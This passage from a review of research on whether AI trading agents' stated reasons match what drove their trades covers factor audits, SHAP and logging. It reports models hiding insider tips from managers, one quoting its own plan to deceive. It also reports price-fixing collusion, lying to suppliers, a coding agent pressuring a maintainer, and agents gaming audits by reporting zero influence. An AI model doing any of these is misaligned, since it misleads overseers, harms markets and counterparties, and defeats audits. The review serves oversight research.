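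They then calculated SHAP values for 250 cases from each dataset. They labeled a factor's impact positive if the correlation between the factor and its SHAP value was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral if it was in between. The table shows how often these labels matched the model's answers, averaged over the three tasks. Random guessing among the three answers would match about 33 percent of the time.

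| Model | Asked for the impact only | Also asked for a brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

AlMarri and colleagues concluded that models can't identify how factors affect their predictions. With only 47 factors in the study, only Gemma did clearly better than guessing, and the small gains from asking for an explanation could be chance. The researchers suspect that models base their answers on the everyday meaning of words such as "cash" and "profit" instead of on how they use the numbers.

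The wording of the question may have caused some of the mismatches. In the bankruptcy task, "positive" meant that a factor made bankruptcy more likely. A model asked about profit's impact on the classification could reasonably answer "positive" because profit is good for a company, or because it helps the prediction. Asking whether higher profit raises or lowers the estimated chance of bankruptcy would avoid the confusion.

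The models also answered in general terms, without seeing a particular company or their own prediction, whereas a trading rationale explains one decision. A closer test would ask the model, right after each prediction, how much each factor had mattered, and compare its answer with the SHAP values for that case. The existing study is evidence that small models describe their general behaviour poorly, but not that the reasons they give for particular decisions omit what drove those decisions.

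SHAP values can be wrong. With 20 factors there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so AlMarri and colleagues sampled four for each case. Even that took about 440 model calls per case for a list of 21 factors. Because they couldn't leave a factor out, they replaced it with values from five typical cases, and a different choice of cases could give different results. Combining one company's profits with another's sales may describe a company that couldn't exist, so a SHAP value can partly reflect how the model responds to unrealistic data. A factor that raises the estimate at both very high and very low values can have a correlation near zero, so the researchers would have labelled it neutral.

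When SHAP is applied to a trading agent, the most important choice is which inputs to vary, because SHAP divides credit only among those. If the company's name stays in every prompt, SHAP can't measure a preference for that company. An agent may also need to see both the name and the date to remember that the price later rose. If a tester varies both, SHAP splits the credit between them, and the tester has to infer that the agent was remembering the rise.

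## Agents that misreport their reasons in insider-trading and price-fixing experiments

An agent's rationale can omit a factor that drove a trade because the agent never treated it as a reason. The price a customer paid for a share, for example, might influence a sale without appearing in the chain of thought or the rationale. In deliberate misreporting, the agent's chain of thought names the factor, but its report gives a different reason. An agent might reason privately that it is buying because of a confidential tip, then tell its manager that it relied on public data.

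A reviewer can catch deliberate misreporting by comparing an agent's chain of thought with its stated rationale. In Nof1's side experiment, for example, a Gemini model's chain of thought included a complaint about a limit that its public output didn't mention. If both texts omit a driver, a tester has to change the inputs to detect it. A driver that appears only in the chain of thought isn't proof of deceit, since a short rationale leaves out a lot. The evidence is stronger if the rationale names a false cause, or if the chain of thought states an intention to hide the real one.

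### A tip, a trade and a report

The best-known experiment on misreporting is *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn. They had GPT-4 play Alpha, an AI managing investments for a fictional firm at risk of bankruptcy. Public analysis recommended holding a stock, but a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger and said management would disapprove of using it. If the model bought the stock, it had to report the trade to its manager.

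GPT-4 traded on the insider tip and then concealed it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) notes that nobody had told the model to lie. The chance of an insider trade differed substantially between prompts that were permissive or stressed profit and prompts that strongly discouraged such trades.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario on seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a high risk of getting caught. They ran each combination 100 times on each model, for a total of 14,000 runs with agents working alone. They did the same with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the decision and reported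 it. Another model judged the results.

| | Agent alone | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid or misstated the tip's role in the report, among runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept to the false account when questioned, among runs with a false report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams produced more false accounts mainly because they traded on the tip more often. After such a trade, the report was false about nine times in ten in both settings. The division of labour may explain some of the extra trades. The information agent's job included passing on relevant private signals, so the deciding agent received the tip in a briefing from another agent on the team.

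Ruthless instructions raised the share of lone-agent runs that did all three to 60 percent. When the firm's survival was at stake, 80 percent of team runs with ethical instructions still ended in a sustained false account, 71 percentage points more than for agents working alone.

In one run, the manager asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had known about the merger in advance. The model reasoned privately that it had acted on inside information and wrote, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response." It then attributed the trade to its algorithms and market trends. This misreporting was clearly deliberate, but the judge assessed only the trade, the report and the follow-up reply, so the rates in the table include false reports whether or not the model had privately named the tip.

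Llama also wrote that private reasoning after the trade, so it too is an after-the-fact explanation. Shkolnikov shows that models can report an earlier choice they never made. He told two models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten options. Every run had been identical until that question, so a choice already made would have produced the same answer each time. In the trading scenario, the tip is still the most likely cause of a purchase, because the public analysis advised against buying. Running the scenario without the tip would show how much it mattered.

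### Results on newer models

Many newer models refuse to make the trade. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, ran the original scenario and 36 rewordings on seven models, 300 times each. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B often traded, and how often they did so depended on details that should not matter. Llama traded in 43 percent of runs when the fictional firm was called Meridian Partners and 88 percent when it was called Phoenix Asset Management.

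The rates also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. In *Low Temperature Evaluations* (2025), the same researchers found that raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen from about 3–5 percent to 30–50 percent.

*Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a follow-up that used 200 rewordings, suggests that the published text may now provoke the behaviour. Llama 3.3 made the trade more than 85 percent of the time with the original wording, but only about 1 percent with much shorter versions. The model may have seen the scenario in its training data and learned how it continues, though the researchers did not establish this. Llama 3.3 is also one of the seven models that Onyame and colleagues tested, so familiarity with the scenario may have inflated their rates too.

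None of these three studies measured false reporting, and an agent that refuses to trade has no trade to misreport. The evidence on the strongest models of 2026 comes from other tasks. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested agents under pressure on tasks that required tools. It found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in the runs with a clear verdict, little by GPT-6 Astra, and the most by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents' deception was mostly falsification, such as claiming that actions they had not completed had succeeded.

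A good record on one test doesn't guarantee a good record on another. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids while running a simulated vending machine business, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs, which built that simulation, reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. The model also falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. The models told these lies to trading partners, not to a supervisor asking why they traded, but the lies still make it hard to dismiss the 2023 result as a quirk of one old model.

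### Temptation and role-play

The scenario combines a failing firm, secret information the model could profit from, and a manager who asks awkward questions. A model that lies under those conditions may rarely lie in ordinary work, so the 31 percent figure is not a forecast for brokerage customers. The experiment was meant to test whether an agent would lie in this way at all. Agents also misbehave outside such tests. Anthropic (2026) cites a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work, to pressure him into changing his mind.

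A second objection is that the model was only acting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that the model doesn't believe the scenario, and instead thinks it has been told to play a deceptive character and that no real user is being misled. Shkolnikov adds that the prompt supplied the role and its aims, so the lie doesn't show that the model has deceptive aims of its own.

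That is a good objection to claims about the model's goals, but it matters less for oversight. A real trading agent also gets its role and aims from a prompt, and a false report misleads the manager whether or not the model is playing a part.

Shkolnikov tested what such concealment depends on by measuring how strongly two 2026 models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, favoured denying that they had received inside information. Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about the tip than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Both models therefore favoured denial more when it could mislead her. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was phrased, and for Qwen it fell to 1 point when the question was framed negatively.

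Other results fit the role-play explanation better. Telling the models to maximize returns made them favour concealment more, even when it would lose them the gains. They may have been following an idea of how a profit-driven trader behaves instead of working out what would earn the most. Spelling out the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis also increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with supplying only a motive.

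Shkolnikov also warns that chance can produce a false answer even when a model favours the true one. In a separate test using factual records, about one in five sampled answers was false in the cases where the sampling settings allowed a false answer. Little can therefore be inferred from a single lie, but chance is a poor explanation for reports that hid the tip in nine out of ten cases across thousands of runs.

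### Pressure that agents do not mention

A simulation of price-fixing in the silver market shows what looks more like omission. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B trade for Deutsche Bank while an agent for UBS asked for help moving the price. The requests came from real chats quoted in a lawsuit, and Margolin varied only how the UBS agent framed them. The model traded in the requested direction on 5 percent of requests with neutral wording, 25 percent when the messages stressed losses that both banks would suffer, and 33 percent when they also made the model responsible for preventing those losses.

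The wording drove some of the trades, but the agents' stated reasoning showed little sign of this. Agents that received the loss messages used words about losses no more often than those that received neutral ones. Across all the framings, terms such as "manipulation" or "collusion" appeared in none of the 55 replies in which agents went along, compared with 52 of the 245 in which they did not. A word search can miss paraphrases. One agent, for example, wrote that it was selling to push the price down for the other bank's benefit, but did not call this misconduct.

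The agents don't seem to have been hiding a judgement that the requests were improper. Margolin returned to each decision and asked the model whether the request was market manipulation. The average probability of a "yes" was about 16 percent, both when the agent had complied and when it had not.

The agents' messages to UBS were a poor guide to their trades. Only 2 of the 55 trades in the requested direction came with a message agreeing to the request, and 31 of the 33 messages of agreement came without such a trade. A compliance officer who read only the chat would have suspected mostly the wrong decisions. Margolin counted any trade in the requested direction, so some of the 55 may have had nothing to do with the request. The framing effect may also be specific to this model. Ministral 3 14B went along with 27 percent of neutral requests and 23 percent of those stressing losses, although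 Margolin ran only five simulations for each wording.

### Faithful reasons for high prices

A faithful rationale can also accompany harmful conduct. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had nine models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. In the two-firm version, both firms used the same model, and each saw its own last price, its rival's last price and its own total profit. The agents could not send each other messages. Lee and Park measured collusion by profit:

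collusion score = (average profit − competitive profit) / (profit under perfect collusion − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means ordinary competition, 1 means perfect collusion, and a negative score means a price war that left the firms worse off than under ordinary competition.

To measure faithfulness, Lee and Park had another model list the causal claims in each agent's reasoning, such as the claim that a rival's price affects the agent's profit. They kept claims that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. They then looked for links in the recorded prices, sales and profits, mainly by testing whether past values of one quantity helped predict another. They measured overlap as the number of links in both the reasoning and the data, divided by the number in either. For the shared links, they also checked whether cause and effect ran in the same direction.

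A separate measure, the intent gap, compares agents' stated reasoning about competition with their prices. Lee and Park used word lists to label the reasoning in each round competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled a price competitive if it undercut the rival's last price, cooperative if it was higher, and neutral if it was about the same. The gap is 0 if each label is as common in the reasoning as in the prices, and 1 if no label appears in both.

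| Model | Collusion score | Overlap | Same direction | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded almost perfectly. According to Lee and Park, it openly stated its intent to cooperate, but its account of cause and effect was among the least accurate of the nine models. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account, yet it earned more than half of the extra profit available from collusion. With three firms, both models colluded less but still earned more than they would have under competition.

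Successful collusion can make accurate reasoning look unfaithful, so Sonnet's low scores may not mean that its reasoning was false. In a three-firm run, Sonnet settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices hardly move, past prices predict little, so the test finds few links even if the agent watches its rivals and would respond to a price cut. Showing the agent an invented price cut would reveal whether it responds, and Lee and Park suggest tests of this kind.

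The intent gap has a similar weakness. Two firms that hold the same monopoly price round after round count as neutral, so a small gap doesn't by itself show that an agent admitted to cooperating. The measure also compares totals, so it would miss an agent that talked of cooperating in the same rounds when it undercut its rival.

These problems weaken the verdict on Sonnet more than the verdict on GPT-5, whose reasoning closely matched its behaviour while its prices stayed high. A faithful rationale may give a confidential tip or a wish to avoid a price war as the reason for a decision. An agent that wrote "I bought because of the merger tip" would be reporting its reason faithfully and confessing to insider trading. High prices don't prove a crime, since competition law usually depends on whether firms agreed to fix them, and these agents could only watch one another's prices. GPT-5's reasoning,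 though accurate, would have given regulators no reason to investigate. Lee and Park conclude that regulators should primarily audit the prices themselves.

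## Testing stated reasons by changing the inputs

Developers and customers who rely on an agent's reasons need to know whether those reasons are true, whereas a regulator can audit prices without reading them. The worked example at the start removed an analyst's rating and a paragraph on earnings, one at a time, to test each. In a factor audit, the tester does this for every input they can edit and compares the results with what the agent says mattered.

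### How a factor audit works

An audit of one decision has five steps:

1. Split the recorded inputs into factors, which are pieces the tester can change separately, such as the rating, the earnings paragraph, the price the customer paid and the company's name.
2. After the agent has traded, ask it for a factor report, a list that gives each factor a number from 0 to 1 for how much it mattered.
3. Write edited versions of the inputs, each with one factor removed or replaced.
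4. Run the agent many times on the original inputs and on each edited version.
5. Compare each reported number with the measured influence.

When the tester asks the agent to report how much each factor influenced a trade, the request has to define the number to report. The definition that best matches what the tester measures is how much less often the agent would have bought without the factor. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) instead asked a model to pick the topics that mattered in a news article and give them weights adding up to 100. Such weights rank the factors but can't show that none of them mattered much. For example, influences of 0.60 and 0.05 become weights of 92 and 8, and so do influences of 0.12 and 0.01. The tester should also send the request in a separate message after the order, because an agent that expects to explain itself may trade differently.

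Many agents give only a written rationale. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a second model to identify which factors such explanations presented as causes. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74 percent of runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70 percent of runs. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

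Removing a factor can reveal different influences than replacing it. In another scenario from Matton and colleagues, a rich man and a low-income man helped at a bake sale, and the question was which of them was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, saying the scenario was ambiguous. When the researchers deleted the men's wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made the models less likely to choose. Swapping the men's wealth can't reveal this effect, because the scenario still mentions it. For a trading agent, removing a buy rating tests whether the presence of a rating affected the trade, while replacing it with a sell rating tests whether it mattered which way the rating pointed.

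*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports a replacement test in which each stock with news received another stock's headlines, rewritten to use the right stock's disguised name. The agents therefore saw the usual kind and amount of news, but about the wrong company. They performed no worse with the replaced news, or with no news at all, even though they had given news as the reason for 29 percent of their decisions in normal runs. The paper cites that 29 percent as evidence that the agents used the news, but this assumes that their stated reasons are accurate, which is what a factor audit should test. The experiment shows that the content of the news didn't improve the agents' decisions. To find out whether it changed them, a tester would have to start the agents from the same account each time and count how often different news led to a different trade.

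### Two controls

The first control, as in the worked example, is a set of runs on the unchanged inputs. An audit needs these runs even at temperature 0, because results can still vary. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a coding model at temperature 0 with no relevant differences between them, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) switched between pass and fail.

The second control is a paraphrase, because rewording the inputs can change an answer without changing any fact. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them. When a sentence was paraphrased instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1 percent. A tester who had run only the swap might have concluded that the model was biased. In a separate test of two Llama models on triage questions, 14 of 24 effects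 were larger than the random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing.

The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the edit does. On one triage question, paraphrasing 5 percent of the text changed 6 percent of a model's answers, and paraphrasing 60 percent changed 14 percent. This control can be too strict, since a paraphrase may shift the meaning slightly, but large effects are still detectable. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. For the trading agent, the control for deleting a two-line rating would be to reword about two lines while keeping every fact in the folder.

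### A score that favours the truth

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, turned the comparison between reported and measured influence into a score:

score = −Σ(pⱼ − D̂ⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the number the agent reports for factor j, D̂ⱼ is the influence the tester measures, and the sum covers the factors tested. The researchers call the result the Counterfactual Brier Score, because it applies the Brier score for forecasts to claims about what would have happened with other inputs. The best possible score is 0. If the agent in the worked example reported 0 for the rating and 0.90 for the earnings paragraph, it would score −(0 − 0.60)² − (0.90 − 0.05)², or about −1.08.

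Measurements are noisy, so even a truthful agent usually loses something. If Δⱼ is the true influence and the measurement is right on average, the expected penalty has two parts:

average of (pⱼ − D̂ⱼ)² = (pⱼ − Δⱼ)² + squared standard error of D̂ⱼ

The agent's report affects only the part containing pⱼ, which is zero when the agent reports the true influence. Telling the truth therefore gives the best average score, as long as the report doesn't affect which factors the tester checks.

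Zhang and colleagues define influence as the chance that the answer flips when the tester replaces the factor. That works for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. But if an agent buys in 90 percent of runs, two runs on the same input differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If removing the earnings paragraph lowers the buy rate to 85 percent, a run with the paragraph and a run without it differ 22 percent of the time. Counting flips would give the paragraph an influence of 0.22, although removing it changed the buy rate by only 0.05. Measuring influence as the difference between buy rates avoids this problem, and the argument for truth applies equally to that measure.

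### Why checking the cited factors rewards silence

Checking every factor takes a lot of work, so a tester may want to check mainly the ones the agent calls important. Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards agents for hiding what drives their trades. In their model, the tester's chance of checking a factor is proportional to the number the agent reports for it, and the tester checks nothing if every number is zero. An agent that reports only zeros is never checked and so loses nothing, while a truthful agent loses a little at each check because of noise.

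Suppose the tester in the worked example can run only one check per decision. The squared standard errors are 0.015 for the rating and 0.011 for the earnings paragraph. A truthful agent reports 0.60 for the rating and 0.05 for the earnings paragraph, so the tester checks the rating 92 percent of the time and the earnings paragraph 8 percent. The agent's expected penalty is 0.92 × 0.015 + 0.08 × 0.011, or about 0.015, while an agent that gives no reasons has a penalty of 0.

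| Reported influence of rating and earnings | Cost if checks follow the report | Cost if each factor has a 50 percent chance | Cost if 10 percent of checks are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: 0.60 and 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Silence: 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Rating hidden: 0 and 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.19 | 0.029 |
| False: 0 and 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

When the tester uses the report to choose which factors to check, an agent can also get a lower penalty than it would for a truthful report. It does this by hiding the rating and reporting the earnings accurately, because the tester then never checks the rating. Requiring the agent to name at least one factor would therefore not solve the problem. When each factor has an even chance of being checked, hiding the rating brings a penalty of about 0.19, and a truthful report clearly has the lowest penalty.

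Giving the agent a bonus for each reported factor that the tester checks creates the opposite fault, because the agent can gain by reporting factors that had no influence. Reporting an influence of p for such a factor incurs an average penalty of p² and earns the bonus B, so the agent gains whenever p is below √B. With a bonus of 0.25, an agent that reports an influence of 0.3 for an irrelevant factor gains an average of 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 per check.

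As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose reserving a minimum share of the checks for factors chosen without looking at the report. In the example, the agent does better by telling the truth than by staying silent once that share exceeds about 7.5 percent. Their proof compares truth only with complete silence, but in their simulations a 10 percent share made truth the best report for about 98 percent of factors. The agent can still gain from small distortions, such as reporting 0.07 instead of 0.05 for the earnings in the example. This is very slightly better for it than the truth because it moves some checks to the factor that is measured with less noise. Choosing all the checks at random removes that advantage.

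### What five models did

The researchers tested the rules on a simulated agent that always worked out its best report, using measured influences from 4,000 answers. When checks followed the report, the agent reported 63.1 percent of factors accurately and reported zero for the other 36.9 percent. With the bonus, it inflated 63.1 percent of factors. The matching figures suggest that 63.1 percent of factors had no influence, so the accurate reports were probably correct zeros, and the agent also reported zero for nearly all the factors that did have influence.

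Five Qwen and DeepSeek models released in 2026 answered 200 questions from each of four tests. The researchers gave these models a list of possible reports with the expected reward beside each. The models overwhelmingly chose silence when checks followed the report and truth when checks did not. This is weak evidence that an agent would game an audit unprompted, because the models only had to pick the largest number from a list. When the researchers described the rule but left out the rewards, the models adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they did hide more when checks followed the report. The incentive would matter more for an agent trained with the score as a reward.

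The models' factor reports were often poor, even though the models had no incentive to distort them. On a rescaled score where 1 is perfect and 0 is worst, the average was 0.965 on maths problems, 0.783 on questions about a set of paragraphs, 0.709 on social judgements and 0.458 on yes-or-no general knowledge questions. An agent that reported 0.5 for every factor would always score at least 0.75, because it could never be off by more than 0.5. The models' averages on social judgements and general knowledge questions were below 0.75.

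Some of the apparent mismatch between stated reasons and behaviour may come from flawed measurements. In one question, Helen fails the maths part of an engineering interview and John excels, and the model is asked who is good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and reported that identity had no influence, but its answer changed when the researchers swapped the two identities. They treat this as hidden reliance on gender. But if the swap made Helen the one who excelled, the correct answer changed too, so the model's new answer isn't evidence that it relied on gender.

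In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash attributed its answer entirely to one paragraph, but the answer changed when the researchers altered any one of ten paragraphs. The original answer was "Not provided in the text", and after minor clean-up, the researchers counted any difference in wording as a new answer. The model may have kept saying that it didn't know, in different words. Anyone auditing a trading agent should likewise decide beforehand whether a small change, such as buying 95 shares instead of 100, counts as a different trade.

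### The same news in two places

Changing one factor at a time fails when the same information appears twice, as with the two takeover articles in the discussion of SHAP. Changing either article alone doesn't affect the trade, so each gets a measured influence of 0. An honest agent that reports 0.9 for both articles then gets a Counterfactual Brier Score penalty of 0.81 on each, while an agent that calls both irrelevant gets no penalty.

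Financial documents often state the same fact in several places. In a study of questions about long documents, *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that for 14 of 26 questions on financial reports, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the marked place. They then gave four models pages that contained such copies. When they covered only the marked place, the models still got 76 to 94 percent of their previously correct answers right, compared with 20 to 53 percent when they covered every copy they had found. Testing one place at a time would have missed the model's dependence on the fact in 41 to 56 percent of cases. Each percentage is based on 25 to 32 questions chosen because the facts they relied on had copies, so these results don't apply to documents in general.

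Redundancy causes the same problem with indicators and agents as with documents. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a lending model with two indicators of the same delinquency, where removing either one alone has no effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical team of three agents that all give the same perfect answer, so removing any one of them doesn't hurt the result. In a system like *TradingAgents*, several analysts who agree could each look irrelevant when removed alone. SHAP would divide the credit among them, but it needs many more runs.

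It takes less work to treat all copies of a fact as one factor and remove them together. In a trading folder, the analyst's rating might also appear in a headline about the upgrade and in the agent's notes from the previous day. Yuan and colleagues automated the search by having a model state the fact, look for other passages that might contain it, and check each one. Covering the passages it found closed 78 percent of the gap between covering one place and covering all of them. Searching only for the number covered three times as much of the page, because a number such as 41 percent can recur with unrelated meanings. The automatic search still found only about half of the pages with copies, so a person should check its results.

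Even removing every copy of a fact from the agent's inputs shows only that the trade depended on that fact, not which copy the agent read. A tester therefore can't fault a rationale for citing one article rather than another that reports the same fact.

### Awkward edits and missing factors

An edited folder may contain something the agent would never see in practice. If the tester deletes news of a takeover but leaves the 20 percent price jump that followed, the agent may respond to the unexplained jump. Replacing both with another stock's news and prices would look more natural, but it would change two factors at once. Zhang and colleagues sometimes replaced a paragraph with a sentence saying that it contained no relevant information, which is also unusual. When they tried two other ways of writing the edits, average scores barely changed, but the estimates for individual factors varied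 noticeably. Testers should therefore try more than one version of each edit before drawing a conclusion about a single trade.

The results also depend on how the tester divides the inputs. When the researchers merged the five factors in the social questions into two groups, the average score rose from 0.709 to 0.794, even though the models' reports were the same. An audit will also miss any factor that nobody thought to list. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour and proposed its own edits. It found that Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A person listing the factors might well have left out the parameter names. A similar investigator could test a trading agent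 with edits such as reversing the order of a price list.

Changing the inputs cannot delete what the model remembers from training, which is a serious gap when trading agents are tested on past markets. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), a study of how such agents trade around earnings and bad news, attributes their only edge to memory. A tester can hide names and dates, as Zhu and colleagues did, or change the facts so that the remembered outcome no longer fits. *Profit Mirage* describes scenarios of the second kind, which alter past prices, indicators or news while preserving properties such as volatility. If an agent still buys after the tester has turned good news into bad, something other than the news is driving the purchase, which could be a memory of the later price, a general bias toward the company, or an input the tester left unchanged. The agent might also ignore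 the altered news because it contradicts what the model remembers.

### How many runs an audit needs

Suppose the tester wants to detect an influence of 0.1, such as a fall in the buy rate from 90 to 80 percent. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

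For rates of 0.90 and 0.80, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 runs with the factor and 200 without it. If the rates are also 0.10 apart but near 0.50, where decisions vary most, the tester needs almost 400 of each.

Testing a folder with ten factors would take about 2,200 runs, with 200 on the original and 200 on each edit. Adding a matched paraphrase for each factor brings the total to 4,200. At an assumed ten cents per run, auditing one decision would cost $420, which may be reasonable after a large loss but not for every trade. Testing ten factors also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, and guarding against that requires even more runs.

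Published tests are much smaller because they look for larger effects or average over many questions. Zhang and colleagues used only three replacements per factor and still made about 14,000 calls per model. Sarfati and colleagues also collected three responses per prompt when they removed news articles from a forecaster's evidence. With three runs per condition, the difference between rates of 90 and 80 percent has a standard error of 0.29, nearly three times the difference itself. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses per prompt and ran 5 to 15 edits in each investigation, at a total cost of roughly $1 to $2. They counted a change of at least 50 percentage points as an effect and one of 15 points or less as no effect, so a change of 10 points would count as no effect.

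A tester can save money by giving every factor 20 or 30 runs and then running more tests on those that look influential. The tester should choose these factors from the measurements, because giving extra runs to the factors the agent cites would again reward it for leaving factors out of its stated reasons. It also helps to measure the model's own probabilities, which are available mainly for models with public weights. If an agent's chance of buying falls from 95 to 85 percent, most pairs of single runs will show no difference, but the probabilities would show the shift directly.

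Pooling decisions further reduces the computation needed. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per question and combined the results across questions, assuming that similar factors have effects of similar size. A brokerage could take 200 past decisions that involved a buy rating and run each one once with the rating and once without it. Those 400 runs would give a good estimate of how much buy ratings affect the agent's decisions on average, but not of how much a rating affected any particular purchase.

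## What records, reruns and reviewers add

A factor audit is possible only if the firm kept the inputs the agent had when it traded. With good records, a reviewer can also check much of a trade without relying on the agent's stated reasons.

### Rebuilding a trade from its records

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes testing a firm's records by whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from them alone. The survey gives a hypothetical example. On Day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5, explaining that the upgrade "signals upside". A loss prompts a review on Day 9.

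| Record | What it tells the reviewer | In the Nvidia example |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | What the agent could have read, and where it came from | The headline arrived on Day 1, but the source feed never carried it |
| Memory | When the agent stored a belief, and which decisions came after it read that belief | The agent stored the belief on Day 1 and read it on Days 3 and 5 |
| Model version and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same agent | The model, prompt and sampling settings in force on Day 5 |
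| Link from order to intent | What the agent set out to do, and whether its mandate allowed it | It intended to buy 1,000 shares, within a limit of 3,000 |
| Approvals | Who let the order through | The head of the trading desk |
| Broker's record | What actually traded | The broker filled only 800 of the last 1,000 shares, so the account held 2,800, although the agent's books showed 3,000 |

A reviewer who had only the rationale would read about an upgrade that never happened. These records let the reviewer trace the Day 5 order to the fake headline, then find the other purchase that followed from it.

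Published research rarely keeps this much. The survey checks for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. None of the studies it reviewed records all five, and the closest record three. Alpha Arena, for example, keeps the inputs, the reasoning and the link between orders and intent. The survey describes its coding as provisional, partly because it had to rely on abstracts or summaries for some studies. Brokerages may keep more than researchers do, as Robinhood's employee test suggests.

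Gaps in memory records matter most when a fault takes time to cause a loss. The survey cites *TradeTrap*, an experiment in which corrupted memory persisted from one session to the next. A reviewer who looked only at the inputs from the day of the loss would miss the cause.

Like any log, these records can't show what influenced the agent. It might have read the stored belief, ignored it and bought because the price was rising. To find out, a tester would have to rerun the Day 5 decision with both the headline and the stored belief removed.

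The records may also have gaps that are hard to notice. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) had two models reconcile accounts in 48 runs, three for each case and model, and then deleted tool calls from the logs. The damaged logs still matched perfectly from run to run, because the same calls were missing each time, and they passed a formatting check. A check for required tools caught only half of them, since the other half came from cases where the tools were optional. Comparing each log with a second one, written as each tool finished, caught them all.

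The same software process wrote both logs, so a fault in it could have corrupted both. The broker's record is stronger evidence of which trades took place because the agent's software doesn't produce it.

### What one rerun can show

An auditor might rerun a disputed decision and treat a matching result as confirmation. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested how often results match by running seven models more than 4,700 times on invented cases involving suspicious transactions, proposed trades and data errors. The four frontier models made the same decision on every run in 50 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model and task.

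Both ends of that range come from the proposed-trades task, the first from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Khatchadourian later dropped that task in *DFAH-Bench* because its test data were inconsistent. Without it, the range is 64 to 94 percent. *DFAH-Bench* also reports that the Claude requests had omitted the intended temperature of 0 and that the software could have silently replaced unreadable answers with a default decision, so the exact figures are uncertain.

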